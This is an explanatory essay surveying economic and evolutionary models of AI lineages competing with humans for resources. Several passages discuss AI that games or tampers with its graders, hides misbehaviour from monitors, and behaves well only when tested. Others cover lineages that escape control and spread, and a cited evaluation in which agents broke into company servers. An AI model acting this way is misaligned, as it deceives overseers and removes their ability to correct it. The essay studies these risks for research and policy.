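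The direction of these results is more reliable than the speed. In Hanson's variant where technology improves with experience, lowering human labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth accelerates without limit. Hanson also cited his own projection from economic history that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. He warned that the uncertainty was large, and no such growth has occurred. The model also doesn't include land or energy as separate inputs, and Hanson assumes that machine workers multiply as fast as employers want them.

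### Korinek's machines that absorb resources

In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek gives scarce resources a central role and describes humans and machines in the same way. Each absorbs resources, supplies labour, and grows or shrinks in number depending on how much it absorbs. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he explains in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. Economists usually treat humans as consumers and machines as investments.

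In the simplest version there is one product and a fixed supply T of something nobody can make more of, such as land:

Y = T^α · (A_h·L_h + A_m·L_m)^(1−α)

L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. Each type has a subsistence level, s_h or s_m, at which its numbers stay constant.

If machines live on wages alone and multiply until those wages only just cover their upkeep, a human doing the same work earns A_h·s_m/A_m, where A_h and A_m are human and machine productivity and s_m is a machine's upkeep. This is too little to live on if machines produce more per unit of upkeep than humans do. The result resembles Tilman's rule because the competitor that can survive on less drives wages below what the other needs.

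Much then depends on who owns the land and the machines. At one extreme, humans own everything and the machines receive only their upkeep. If the machines are productive enough, the economy then supports more humans than it could without them. Korinek remarks that the machines in this case could equally be "emancipated but broke". At the other extreme, the machines own everything and produce only for one another. Korinek uses this case to reject the common idea that an economy needs humans as customers.

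Between these extremes humans and machines share the land. Korinek shows that if machine productivity keeps growing, human wages and human numbers both fall towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- Humans keep all the property, and machines have no property rights.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into the things humans consume.
- Human labour stays essential to something that machines cannot do without.

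The condition about fixed resources is the economic equivalent of separate habitats with separate supplies. It looks the hardest to meet because people and data centres both need land and energy.

Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz considered two ways such competitors could arise. Rich people might enhance themselves until they were in effect a different species, or autonomous machines might separate from humanity. According to the Darden School of Business, they concluded that in both cases the more productive group would gain a growing share of scarce resources and eventually push most people below subsistence.

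Wages fall in this equation because the supply of land is fixed. Suppose land receives 30% of income (α = 0.3) and machines increase the effective workforce tenfold. Wages then fall by half and landowners gain, whereas wages would stay the same if the amount of land also grew tenfold. Something similar happened before industrialisation, when land was the main scarce input. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says that an additional person then produced roughly what they ate. But competing machines would be a new pressure, because people displaced by cheaper labour would not leave land free for those who remained.

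### When wages no longer cover subsistence

Suppose a machine can do one person's work for $1,000 a year, while a person needs $5,000 a year to live. Employers will not pay a human much more than $1,000 for work a machine does equally well, so nobody can live on that wage. But someone with $100,000 invested at 5% receives $5,000 a year and can live without working.

What people own matters as well as how much. Suppose $2,000 of the $5,000 goes on things whose price depends on land, such as housing and food, and competition for land doubles those prices. The same person then needs $7,000 and is $2,000 short. At a 5% return, they would need $140,000 in savings. If the $100,000 had been in land whose rent also doubled, they would receive $10,000 and be better off than before.

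In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) suggests steering technological progress, and also suggests regular subsistence payments or a "human reservation" in which people hold restricted property rights. The restriction matters because a person who owned land outright could sell it to the highest bidder, spend the money and then have nothing left to meet the higher prices. Subsistence payments would have to rise with the price of land, or recipients would face the same shortfall.

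### How quickly wealth could change hands

Suppose digital lineages hold 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows 20 percentage points a year faster than human wealth, continuously compounded. They hold half when

(1/99) · e^(0.2t) = 1, which gives t = ln 99 / 0.2 ≈ 23 years.

If human wealth grows at 5% a year, it will have roughly tripled by then. After another 23 years, the digital share would reach 99%, and humans would be about ten times as rich as they were at the start.

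The 20-point gap is the most important assumption. If the lineages and the humans earn the same return, the gap has to come from a difference in spending. With returns of 25%, this could happen if humans spent a fifth of their wealth every year and the lineages reinvested everything. With returns of 5%, humans would have to run down their savings to fall behind that fast. A 3-point gap is easier to imagine today, and it would take about 153 years to raise the digital share from 1% to half. Korinek writes that machines could accumulate resources within the market through productivity and patience. He adds that they might also take resources outside the market, through superior intelligence or force, and gives computer viruses as an example.

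### Recent models of work and scarcity

Human workers fare better in later models, often because these models make different assumptions about what stays scarce. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into tasks of varying complexity and lets machines take over ever more complex ones. Wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to the accumulation of capital. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever.

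Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, supposes that computers can do all economically valuable work. He calls work that growth cannot continue without bottleneck work, and the rest supplementary work. Computers eventually take over all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo thinks most of what people do for a living is not important enough to automate, because computing power has more valuable uses.

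In Restrepo's model, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. Output eventually rises in direct proportion to computing power and labour, so an extra worker adds about as much when there are a trillion machines as when there are a billion. Labour's share of income still falls to zero because the rest of the economy keeps growing, but workers do not necessarily get poorer. Whether they could live on their wages depends on prices, and land could still become unaffordable.

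*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also sets aside the problem that worried Korinek by assuming that energy and complementary hardware will not limit growth. That may be reasonable for a few decades, since people can build power stations, but it is harder to defend for a population of machines that keeps doubling on one planet. Growth could raise most people's living standards for a long time before scarce land and energy began to lower them.

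### Letting humans choose which AIs to restore

None of these growth models includes Cowen's point that people choose which AIs to reproduce. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) similarly notes that at first humans will decide which AI lineages get computing power. Lo and Zhao build such choices into a model where humans and AI affect each other's growth.

Lo and Zhao define an AI instance as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. Each AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, so a human generation contains between 25 and 120 of them. An instance can use everything it earns to multiply, which they call self-directed behaviour, or give up a fraction c of its earnings to provide a service to humans, which they call aligned behaviour.

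Helping humans takes effort, so if all lineages benefit from a thriving human population, the ones that help will lose ground to those that don't. Shared failures can prevent this. All the instances in a lineage use the same weights, so one fault can bring them all down. After such a shock, which happens with probability p in each cycle, humans restore some of the instances and tend to favour the helpful ones. A lineage that never helped, and cannot restart itself, might not survive its first bad failure. Natural selection can therefore favour a lineage that spends part of its effort helping people as insurance against such failures.

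Let s be the probability that humans restore an aligned instance, with 1 − s for a self-directed one. Let h_A be the lineage's ability to restore itself and h_H the humans' ability to restore it. If humans give no other reward, and as long as s is above one half, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p) · (1 − s + h_A/h_H) / (2s − 1)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and one if it gives more than one. With a 2% chance of a shock per cycle and a 10% cost of helping, f is 20% even when humans never make a mistake and the lineage cannot restore itself at all. If humans choose correctly 95% of the time, f falls to about 15%. If the lineage can also restore itself a tenth as well as humans can, f is about 4%.

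Lo and Zhao also ask how much aligned behaviour humans need. They assume that aligned instances raise human population growth, that self-directed ones lower it, and that both effects grow with the ratio of AI to humans. If the benefit and the harm per instance are equal and have no upper limit, at least half of AI behaviour has to be aligned. In the example above, selection never favours more than 20% aligned behaviour. If AI can also outgrow humans without humans restoring it, the human population eventually falls to zero even though some AI behaviour is still helpful.

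A lineage that depends entirely on humans cannot do this. As the human population shrank, nobody would be left to restore the AI after a shock, so AI numbers would fall and the harm would decrease. The incentive to help humans is less secure. If a lineage can restore itself even a little, the incentive weakens as the AI population grows and limited human help is spread over more instances. In any lineage, it also weakens if people stop checking which instances deserve help, which they might do because checking takes effort and those who skip it still share the benefits.

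Humans do better if they also reward helpful instances in normal times, which resembles Cowen's idea of contracts. If the reward is B times an instance's normal earnings, selection favours fully aligned behaviour whenever (2s − 1)·B is at least c. With 90% accuracy and a 10% cost of helping, a reward of 12.5% of normal earnings is enough. This is the model's most hopeful result, but the total reward would grow with the number of instances, and humans would need enough income to keep paying it.

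In the model, when people judge AI behaviour imperfectly, very strong penalties can favour lineages that only appear to comply or that evade control. Once the restrictions end, the behaviour they produced gradually disappears unless humans keep rewarding it.

Lo and Zhao assume rather than show that self-directed AI harms humans, and their model has no prices, wages or land that could explain the harm. They also treat willingness to check AI behaviour as an inherited trait that spreads or dies out over human generations. Up to 120 AI generations pass in each human generation, so governments would have to act long before inheritance made much difference, and they could fund the checks through taxes.

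## Whether natural selection would act on AI systems: the argument from evolutionary biology

Lo and Zhao's model assumes that AI lineages evolve by natural selection. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether they already do or ever will. Cowen was answering Hendrycks's claim, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), that AI agents are likely to meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and that evolution will then push them towards traits that are bad for people.

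### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Many AI agents will exist, and they will differ from one another.
2. New AI agents will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some kinds will spread more than others.
4. Competition between firms and between states will largely decide which kinds spread, and will weaken safety measures along the way.
5. Selection of this sort tends to favour selfish behaviour.
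6. So the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and if they are also more capable than humans, humans could lose control of their future.

Today's AI systems offer evidence of variation, resemblance and unequal spread. Companies sell rival models, and customers adapt them further. Developers build new models with code, data and methods from old ones. Some models have a vast number of users, while others have almost none. Hendrycks sets a low bar for resemblance, counting even a system that only imitates an earlier one as its successor. This variety may not last, because one developer could pull far ahead of the rest. Hendrycks thinks that unlikely, because users want specialised systems and a mixed group of systems tends to make better decisions than a single one.

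Software can meet these conditions without being dangerous. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, which evolved without harming anyone as Chrome's features spread, rivals copied them and Internet Explorer died out. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claims about competition and selfishness.

The claim about competition rests partly on history. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and nobody can inspect its reasons in the same way. Large language models picked up abilities that their developers neither planned nor predicted. At each step developers gained performance and gave up some understanding. This doesn't show that they would also give up obedience, which may be harder because customers can tolerate a program that nobody understands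 more easily than one that ignores instructions.

The rest of the claim about competition is a forecast. Hendrycks expects firms to check their AI agents carefully at first, then stop because checking costs money and months have passed without a correction. In his example, a company that once gave its advertising system detailed descriptions will tell it to produce another campaign like the last one, and will later hand over bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. He expects firms that refuse to delegate in this way to lose to competitors that do.

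Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, even if the agent has no selfish intention. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals because lions that did this left more descendants. By one estimate, these killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths. Hendrycks expects something similar in AI mainly because a scrupulous agent has fewer options. An agent with the rule "don't get caught" can do everything open to an agent with the rule "never break the law", and can also break the law when it can avoid detection.

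Having more options is an advantage only as long as other people don't react to them. A bank may pay extra for an agent that is unable to steal, just as it pays for a safe its own staff cannot open alone. An unscrupulous agent does better when customers can't tell the difference, or when the harm falls on someone else. Hendrycks has a stronger case for traits that make a system hard to remove. A company is more likely to keep an AI system it has built into its daily operations than one it can easily switch off, even if the first is no better.

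Even if all this is right, selection among AI systems is different from selection of AI systems over humans, which is the claim in the paper's title. For that claim, Hendrycks relies on the advantages of digital minds, such as speed, memory and easy copying. These advantages explain why employers might replace human workers, but in the growth models above, how people fare afterward depends on ownership and the supply of land and energy.

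### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, published a more cautious version of the argument, *Evolvable AI*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They ask under what conditions AI systems could undergo Darwinian evolution, and they distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as a seed company does when it breeds maize. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without anyone choosing the criteria. Their example of the second is Tierra, a software world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

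Some current systems are harder to classify. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of AI agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. The changes can improve the agents' ability to make further changes. Müller and colleagues see techniques like this as edging towards an ecosystem. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees. He argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the system is a breeding programme, however inventive, because people set all the coding tests that decide which agents have offspring. He seems to be right about this system, since the agents write their own changes but don't choose what counts as success or find their own hardware.

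AI systems could evolve much faster than organisms in either scenario, partly because copies keep what the original learned, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he built at work. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that evolvable AI could also improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. It could combine ready-made parts too. Developers already add skills to existing models with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and merge models by blending their weights. A useful part can therefore move between lineages, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

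Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeding AI systems is safe. Farmers have bred animals for traits like the taste of their milk or the colour of their fur, which don't make the animals harder to control. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which is what lets humans control other species. A harmful replicator also doesn't have to be intelligent. The rabies virus manipulates mammals far more intelligent than itself, so AI systems might become dangerous well before they match human intelligence.

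Their sharpest warning is that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a million copies of a self-copying program are loose on the internet and that 100 of them are good at hiding. Each month defenders delete 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the hidden ones, and each survivor then makes two more. The ordinary type shrinks by 97% a month and is soon gone. The hidden type grows by half each month, so after 20 months the defenders face more than 330,000 copies that are harder to delete than the ordinary ones were.

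The example depends on the hidden type already existing and tripling between sweeps. If survivors only doubled, the hidden copies would stay at about 100, and if they multiplied more slowly than that, they would die out too. Imperfect control can still eliminate every type if it removes copies faster than the hardiest type replaces them.

Müller and colleagues mainly propose keeping AI reproduction under central human control, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says must be "absolute and complete". That would be hard to achieve because developers have published the weights of many capable models, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can copy them. The proposal also doesn't specify which systems regulators should worry about. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want auditors to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They suggest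 checking five properties: whether a system can start new instances by itself, whether changes persist from one instance to the next, how new variants arise, what selects among them, and what the system can reach, such as cloud servers or robots. They would also require developers to keep lineage records and ban systems from acquiring cloud computing on their own.

### The domestication argument

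Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, had already answered Hendrycks by comparing AI systems to domesticated animals. They argue that evolution doesn't always produce selfishness, because the result depends on what is selected and who controls reproduction. Wolves had to compete for food and mates, while people decided which dogs would breed and favored those that pleased them. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems evolve and agree that superintelligent systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

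On this view, the market selects AI systems in something like the way breeders select dogs. Companies, regulators and customers want systems that are obedient and helpful, though Boudry adds that the resulting systems are sometimes annoyingly cautious and flattering. Greater intelligence need not change this. Programmers have made chess computers stronger for decades, and the best ones now beat every human grandmaster but are no harder to switch off. Chess is a narrow example, though, because a general agent might need money, passwords and other computers for its work, none of which a chess program can use.

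Müller and colleagues objected that nobody is in charge of this breeding. Hobbyists and competitors copy and modify open models, platforms select for engagement, and criminals select for the ability to attack. Boudry replied that dogs and crops had no central breeding programme either. Thousands of farmers produced many different breeds by making their own choices, often without much thought. He argues that varied breeders make AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type. A criminal who breeds a program for fraud is still a breeder, and the harm comes from the criminal's purposes, just as the harm from cigarettes comes from tobacco companies' pursuit of profit.

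That distinction matters more to a forecaster than to a victim of the fraud. A program bred for fraud will become better at fraud, but nothing pushes it to outnumber people unless more copies bring in more money. However, variety among breeders gives little protection if a single variant can multiply without them, because one escaped lineage is enough to start a feral population.

Boudry thinks such an escape is likely at some point. He expects obedient AI systems to hunt down the feral ones in an arms race that neither side wins permanently, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a parasite that wiped out its hosts would die too, which isn't true of a competitor for the same resources. Early humans depended on mammoths much less than a parasite depends on its host, and Boudry concedes in a footnote that humans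 helped drive several large animals to extinction. Feral AI would at first resemble a parasite, because people run the power stations and build the chips it needs. It would become more like a competitor if machines took over that work.

A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs differ from wolves because they descend from animals that people bred. They still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. An escaped AI system would likewise begin with the habits its developers trained into it. How long those habits lasted would depend on whether they helped it survive. Lo and Zhao's model suggests that they would fade once people stopped rewarding them.

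### What buyers can't see

Human selection can act only on what humans notice. In July 2026 the journal published *Domesticated, not feral*, a short version of Boudry's criticisms. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that people will increasingly have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare and catastrophic failures.

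Testing can miss a rare fault that later appears many times in use. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every million tasks. A developer who tests it on 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it a billion tasks, they will run into the fault about a thousand times.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders have always worked like this, choosing dogs by appearance and temperament for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This is true, but a dog doesn't realise it is being judged and behave better until the judging ends. A model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests, and selection by test results cannot distinguish it from a model that always behaves well.

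A buyer's choice can favour the dishonest version of a product even though no buyer wants to be deceived. Let g be the extra sales that a deceptive system wins while nobody notices, L the sales it loses if people find out, and d the chance that they do. The deceptive version sells better on average when

(1 − d)·g > d·L

If deception adds 10% to a seller's sales and discovery eliminates all of them, deception raises expected sales as long as the chance of discovery is below about 9%. Preventing deception therefore depends on detecting it as much as on good intentions. This also explains why a market can produce reliable calculators but unreliable, flattering advice, since anyone can check a sum, while a user who enjoys agreeable advice may never learn that it was wrong.

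Boudry objects to applying the word "deception" to language models. In biology a deceiver gains something, but a language model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools the person it is talking to. He thinks a model that writes something deceitful is continuing a story in the way its human-written training text would. He also points out that developers retrain models that deceive, so deception lowers a model's fitness.

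He may well be right about what happens inside a single conversation, but a deceptive habit can spread even if no model gains anything from it. If people rate flattering answers highly, training keeps the weights that produce flattery, and later models inherit them. Retraining removes only the deception that developers detect. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped writing it down. Lo and Zhao also mention a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in breaking into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Such an intrusion escapes human control for a time, but the agents were still some way from being a population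 that lives and multiplies without humans.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Müller and colleagues want regulation now, as a precaution against a possible collapse of society, and they cite laboratory tests in which AI systems copied themselves. Boudry thinks precaution has a bad record, citing opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified rice, where he says people gave up benefits larger than the dangers they avoided. But he too supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. They disagree mostly about how close such agents are.

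### Exact copies and new variants

Exact digital copying seems to undermine the whole evolutionary argument. A computer can compare a copied file with the original and recopy it if a single bit is wrong. Copying without errors produces no mutations, so selection soon runs out of variation to act on.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to extend Darwin's reasoning beyond biology, shows what exact copying changes. Let z be some trait of an instance, w the number of successors it leaves, and Δz the difference between the instance and its successors. The change in the average trait from one generation to the next is

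Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

where a bar marks an average, Cov is the covariance (how far the trait and the number of successors rise and fall together) and E is the average over all instances. The covariance part is the effect of selection. The other part is the effect of changes made between one generation and the next, and exact copying sets it to zero.

Suppose half of all instances belong to version A, which refuses 90% of improper requests, and half to version B, which refuses 50%. The average is 70%. Customers dislike refusals, so B leaves three copies for each copy of A. If the copies are exact, the average falls to 60%, and it keeps falling towards 50% as B takes over. Exact copying can't push it lower, because it never creates a version that refuses less often than B. If the developer instead retrains every copy to refuse ten percentage points more than its predecessor, the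 average returns to 70%, which exactly cancels the first round of selection.

If AI systems are copied exactly, natural selection can only change how common the existing types are. This can still have large effects if one of those types is dangerous, and the change can be quick when copies are easy to make. But evolving complex forms from simple ones, as happened in biology, requires a steady supply of new variants. New variants of AI systems come from further training, deliberate redesign by people or by other AI systems, and the recombination of modules. Each of these is a much better source than random error, because most random changes to a working program break it.

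Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate how much difference this makes in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In their model, each individual chooses between two actions, and in every generation only one of the actions allows anyone to reproduce. Suppose action a works in 80% of generations. A lineage that always chooses a grows fastest until the first generation in which a fails, then goes extinct. The best lineage in the long run has 80% of its members choose a and 20% choose b. A lineage whose members split evenly has a long-run growth factor about 18% smaller per generation, a difference of about 0.19 in logarithmic growth.

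With selection alone, the better lineage has to outgrow the other. If it starts as one in a million, it needs about 72 generations on average to match the other's size. If it starts as one in a billion, it needs about 108, and if no individual has the right behaviour, it never catches up. Inherited learning removes the need for some individual to have that behaviour by luck. If each generation closes half of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best one, an evenly split lineage cuts its loss from 0.19 to about 0.004 in three generations. Lo and Zhao then add agents that generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. These agents improve faster still when learning works well enough. Testing more variants can help a lot on an easy problem, but the benefit levels off on a hard one.

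If the developer's test rewards something other than what the developer wanted, faster adaptation brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their scores keep improving. In the model, natural selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the mistake, though perhaps slowly. This reverses the usual worry about breeders and ecosystems, because the breeder's test causes the problem and selection by the environment corrects it. But the environment selects for growth, so the correction is good for people only if growth depends on serving them.

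Exact copying could also be used to stop evolution on purpose. In a 2004 paper, Bostrom considered how eudaemonic agents could avoid losing to more efficient rivals. They could try to keep such rivals from arising. Exact copying would help by removing accidental mutation, but somebody could still build a rival deliberately, and the competitive advantage would tempt people to do so. They could also change the environment so that rivals lose their advantage, for instance by taxing or restricting them. Bostrom argues that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy of this second kind would work, which would require a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level.

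*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals exactly and to build institutions that pursue those goals for millions of years or more. Human institutions drift because their founders die and successors read the founding documents differently. A digital institution could store its founding minds and restart one whenever a question of interpretation came up.

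Storage errors would not be much of an obstacle. Suppose a mind takes up a trillion bits and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. A single stored copy would pick up about a million errors a year. Now suppose there are five copies in different places, and a yearly repair sets each bit to the value that most of the copies have. If the copies fail independently, we would expect one error in 100,000 years.

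Lock-in is feasible on this argument, but it would take an institution powerful enough that no rival could overthrow it and disciplined enough that its members never chose to change it. An institution competing with others could not easily avoid changing. If one did achieve lock-in, the minds in charge at the time would decide which minds prevail and how many copies of any others to allow, so reproduction rates would no longer determine the outcome.

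### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

All of these arguments treat humans and AI systems as separate populations. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has suggested that they might instead become parts of one. Natural selection has occasionally come to act on new, larger units, as when genes joined into chromosomes, two ancient microbes merged into the kind of cell that makes up plants and animals, and single cells gave rise to bodies. Biologists call these events major evolutionary transitions in individuality. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* uses the term only when a new, clearly defined, higher-level unit of selection emerges.

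Selection can act on a human and an AI system as a unit only if the pair reproduces as a pair and pairs differ in ways that their successors inherit. Dependence alone is not enough. People have depended on wheat for thousands of years, but farmers and their wheat still reproduce separately. By contrast, each family might have an AI device that learned from its owners, and parents might pass copies of it to their children. A device that helped its family raise healthy children would then spread along with the family, and one that harmed the family would disappear with it. Over many generations, selection would favour combinations of family and device that worked well.

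Biologists expect partners to have more closely shared interests when they pass from parent to child together than when one can spread to strangers. Present AI systems spread mostly in the second way. A company trains one model and supplies it to millions of unrelated people, so the model's success doesn't depend on whether any particular user has children. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes social influence, feedback loops and growing human dependence on AI as early signs of a possible transition. These link humans and AI more closely, which may be a first step, but none of them makes a human and an AI system reproduce together.

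Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers new individuals that arise from within a lineage. This may be a better model for AI than the merger of two microbes. People made AI systems and trained them largely on human writing, so the systems did not originate as an independent species.

If a transition did happen, asking whether digital minds had outreproduced humans would be a little like asking whether mitochondria have outreproduced human cells. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy, descend from one of the two microbes that merged. Many human cells contain hundreds of them, but nobody takes this to mean that mitochondria prevailed over the cells. Mitochondria have also lost most of their genes and can no longer live on their own. Under Rainey's idea, humans would not necessarily be the partner that kept control.

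## Experiments with self-copying programs and AI models

Since around 1990, researchers have built small software worlds in which programs copy themselves, change through random errors, and compete for memory and processor time. This work, called digital evolution, lets them test directly whether the program that copies itself fastest takes over. They can rerun a program's evolution as often as they like, whereas biologists cannot rerun the domestication of wolves with different breeders.

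### Tierra and its parasites

Müller and colleagues use Tierra as their example of an ecosystem scenario. The evolutionary biologist Thomas Ray first described it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) and gave a fuller account in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. Tierra is a simulated computer that runs on a real one. Its programs use a machine language that works nowhere else, so they cannot spread to other machines. Ray also designed the language to tolerate random changes, which almost always break an ordinary program.

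The memory had room for about 60,000 instructions, the elementary steps of a program. Ray started each run with a single 80-instruction program that he had written by hand and that only copied itself. All the programs took turns on the processor. Once memory was about 80% full, a routine that Ray called the reaper began deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that made errors. Instructions occasionally changed at random, both during copying and while programs sat in memory. A program could read and run its neighbours' code but could not overwrite it.

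Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. A single error could make a program register a point near its middle as its end, so that it copied only the first 45 of its 80 instructions. The offspring lacked the copying code and could not reproduce alone, but it could run the copying code of a full-length program nearby, and it had only 45 instructions to copy.

This gave the parasites an advantage, but they did not take over. When full-length programs became scarce, most parasites had no copying code within reach, and the reaper removed them. The full-length programs then recovered, and the two populations kept rising and falling in turn.

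In longer runs, relationships evolved that Ray had not programmed. Programs of 79 instructions became resistant to the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite later got around the resistance. Ray also found what he called hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, the code used the parasite's processor time to make more hyper-parasites. This drove the parasites extinct. Later, 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only beside others like themselves, as did 27-instruction "cheaters" that sat between them and captured the processor as one neighbour passed it to the next.

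Among programs that could copy themselves without help, speed was a good predictor of success. Ray turned off mutation and made the 79-instruction type compete with longer types, under a rule that favoured short programs. It coexisted with types of 80 and 81 instructions, and drove a 93-instruction type extinct after about 6 million executed instructions. An 89-instruction type died out in under a million. It was shorter than the 93-instruction type, but needed about 40% more steps than normal to copy itself.

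Evolution also made the programs much faster at copying themselves. The original needed 839 processor steps to copy itself for the first time, and a 22-instruction descendant needed 146, so the descendant could make nearly six copies while the original made one. But runs that differed only in their random numbers stopped shrinking at different lengths, and some never got below 27 or 30 instructions, however long they continued.

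Ray's rule for sharing out processor time determined whether short programs had an advantage. When every program got turns of equal length, short ones did better because they could finish a copy in fewer turns. When turn length increased more than proportionally with program length, longer programs did better, and one run produced programs of over 23,000 instructions. Under a rule meant to be neutral, programs stayed near the original length for a long time and then abruptly gave way to types of roughly 400 to 800 instructions. Whoever allocates computing power to AI systems has a similar influence over which of them spread.

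The outcome also depended on which other types were present. Ray ran a community of 20 self-copying types for 30 million instructions, and only the eight shortest survived. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 types survived, including the parasite.

### When the slower copier wins

In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), Wilke and colleagues tested whether a program that copies itself slowly but tolerates mutations could outcompete a faster one that mutations damage more easily. They used Avida, a software world that works much like Tierra. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors in identical conditions, except that mutations were four times as common in one.

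In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant type from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart from the high-mutation population. Wilke and colleagues made the two types in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the faster type won at low mutation rates, but the slower type won when the rate was raised enough.

The slower types won because more of their mutated descendants still copied well. Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape in which height represents copying speed and each sideways step is a mutation. The fast types sat on high, narrow peaks, where one mutation could greatly reduce copying speed, while the slow types sat on lower, flatter ground. The researchers named the result "survival of the flattest". In Caltech's account of the work, Wilke describes it as a trade-off between speed and robustness.

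An invented example shows how the switch happens. Suppose a fast program has 80 instructions that must all be right, while a slow one has 40. In the time the slow program makes one copy, the fast one makes 1.5. If each of these instructions has a chance μ of going wrong during copying, the expected number of working copies in that time is

fast program: 1.5 · (1 − μ)^80

slow program: (1 − μ)^40

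With no errors, the fast program leads the slow one by 1.5 to 1. At an error rate of 0.5% it still leads, by 1.00 to 0.82. They are level at about 1%, and at 2% the slow program leads by 0.45 to 0.30.

A computer can copy a model's weights without errors, so this effect gives slow-copying AI systems no advantage when people start more instances. It could matter for a lineage that redesigns or retrains itself in every generation, since a bad change could ruin all the copies that inherit it. Results from twelve pairs of tiny programs are weak evidence about such AI systems, but they do show that the type that copies itself faster can still lose, which is a problem for any definition of fitness based on copying speed alone.

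### Copying that nobody wrote

In Tierra and Avida, a person wrote the first self-copying program. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether copying would appear without this help. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes (a byte can store one letter of text). Their language had only ten commands, so most random bytes did nothing, but some of the commands could copy a single byte from one place to another.

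In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran the combined code and split the pairs. It never scored, added or removed programs. A program could spread only if running it happened to copy its own code over its partner's.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected a takeover by measuring how far a compression program could shrink the soup, after allowing for how common each character was. Many copies of the same text shrink far more than random noise does. Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of 1,000 runs. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation, because programs were already altering themselves and each other. Only three of the 1,000 runs showed a takeover within 128 rounds, so self-copying programs were rarely present by chance at the start.

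They also put one working self-copier, written by hand, into a random soup. It had practically no rivals, yet it took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. Half the time, the computer placed it second in its pair, where its partner's code ran first and could destroy it. A new type can easily die out while there are only a few copies, however well it copies itself. One escaped AI lineage might be enough to start a feral population, but by the same reasoning many escapes could fail to start one.

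Self-copying programs also took longer to spread when they could reach only their neighbours. If any two programs can meet, a self-copier that doubles every round needs about 17 doublings to fill a soup of 131,072 programs. On a square grid of the same size, its descendants have to advance from neighbour to neighbour across a width of about 362 programs, and faster copying helps little once a program's neighbours are all copies of itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that the time to take over their own grid grew with the length of its sides.

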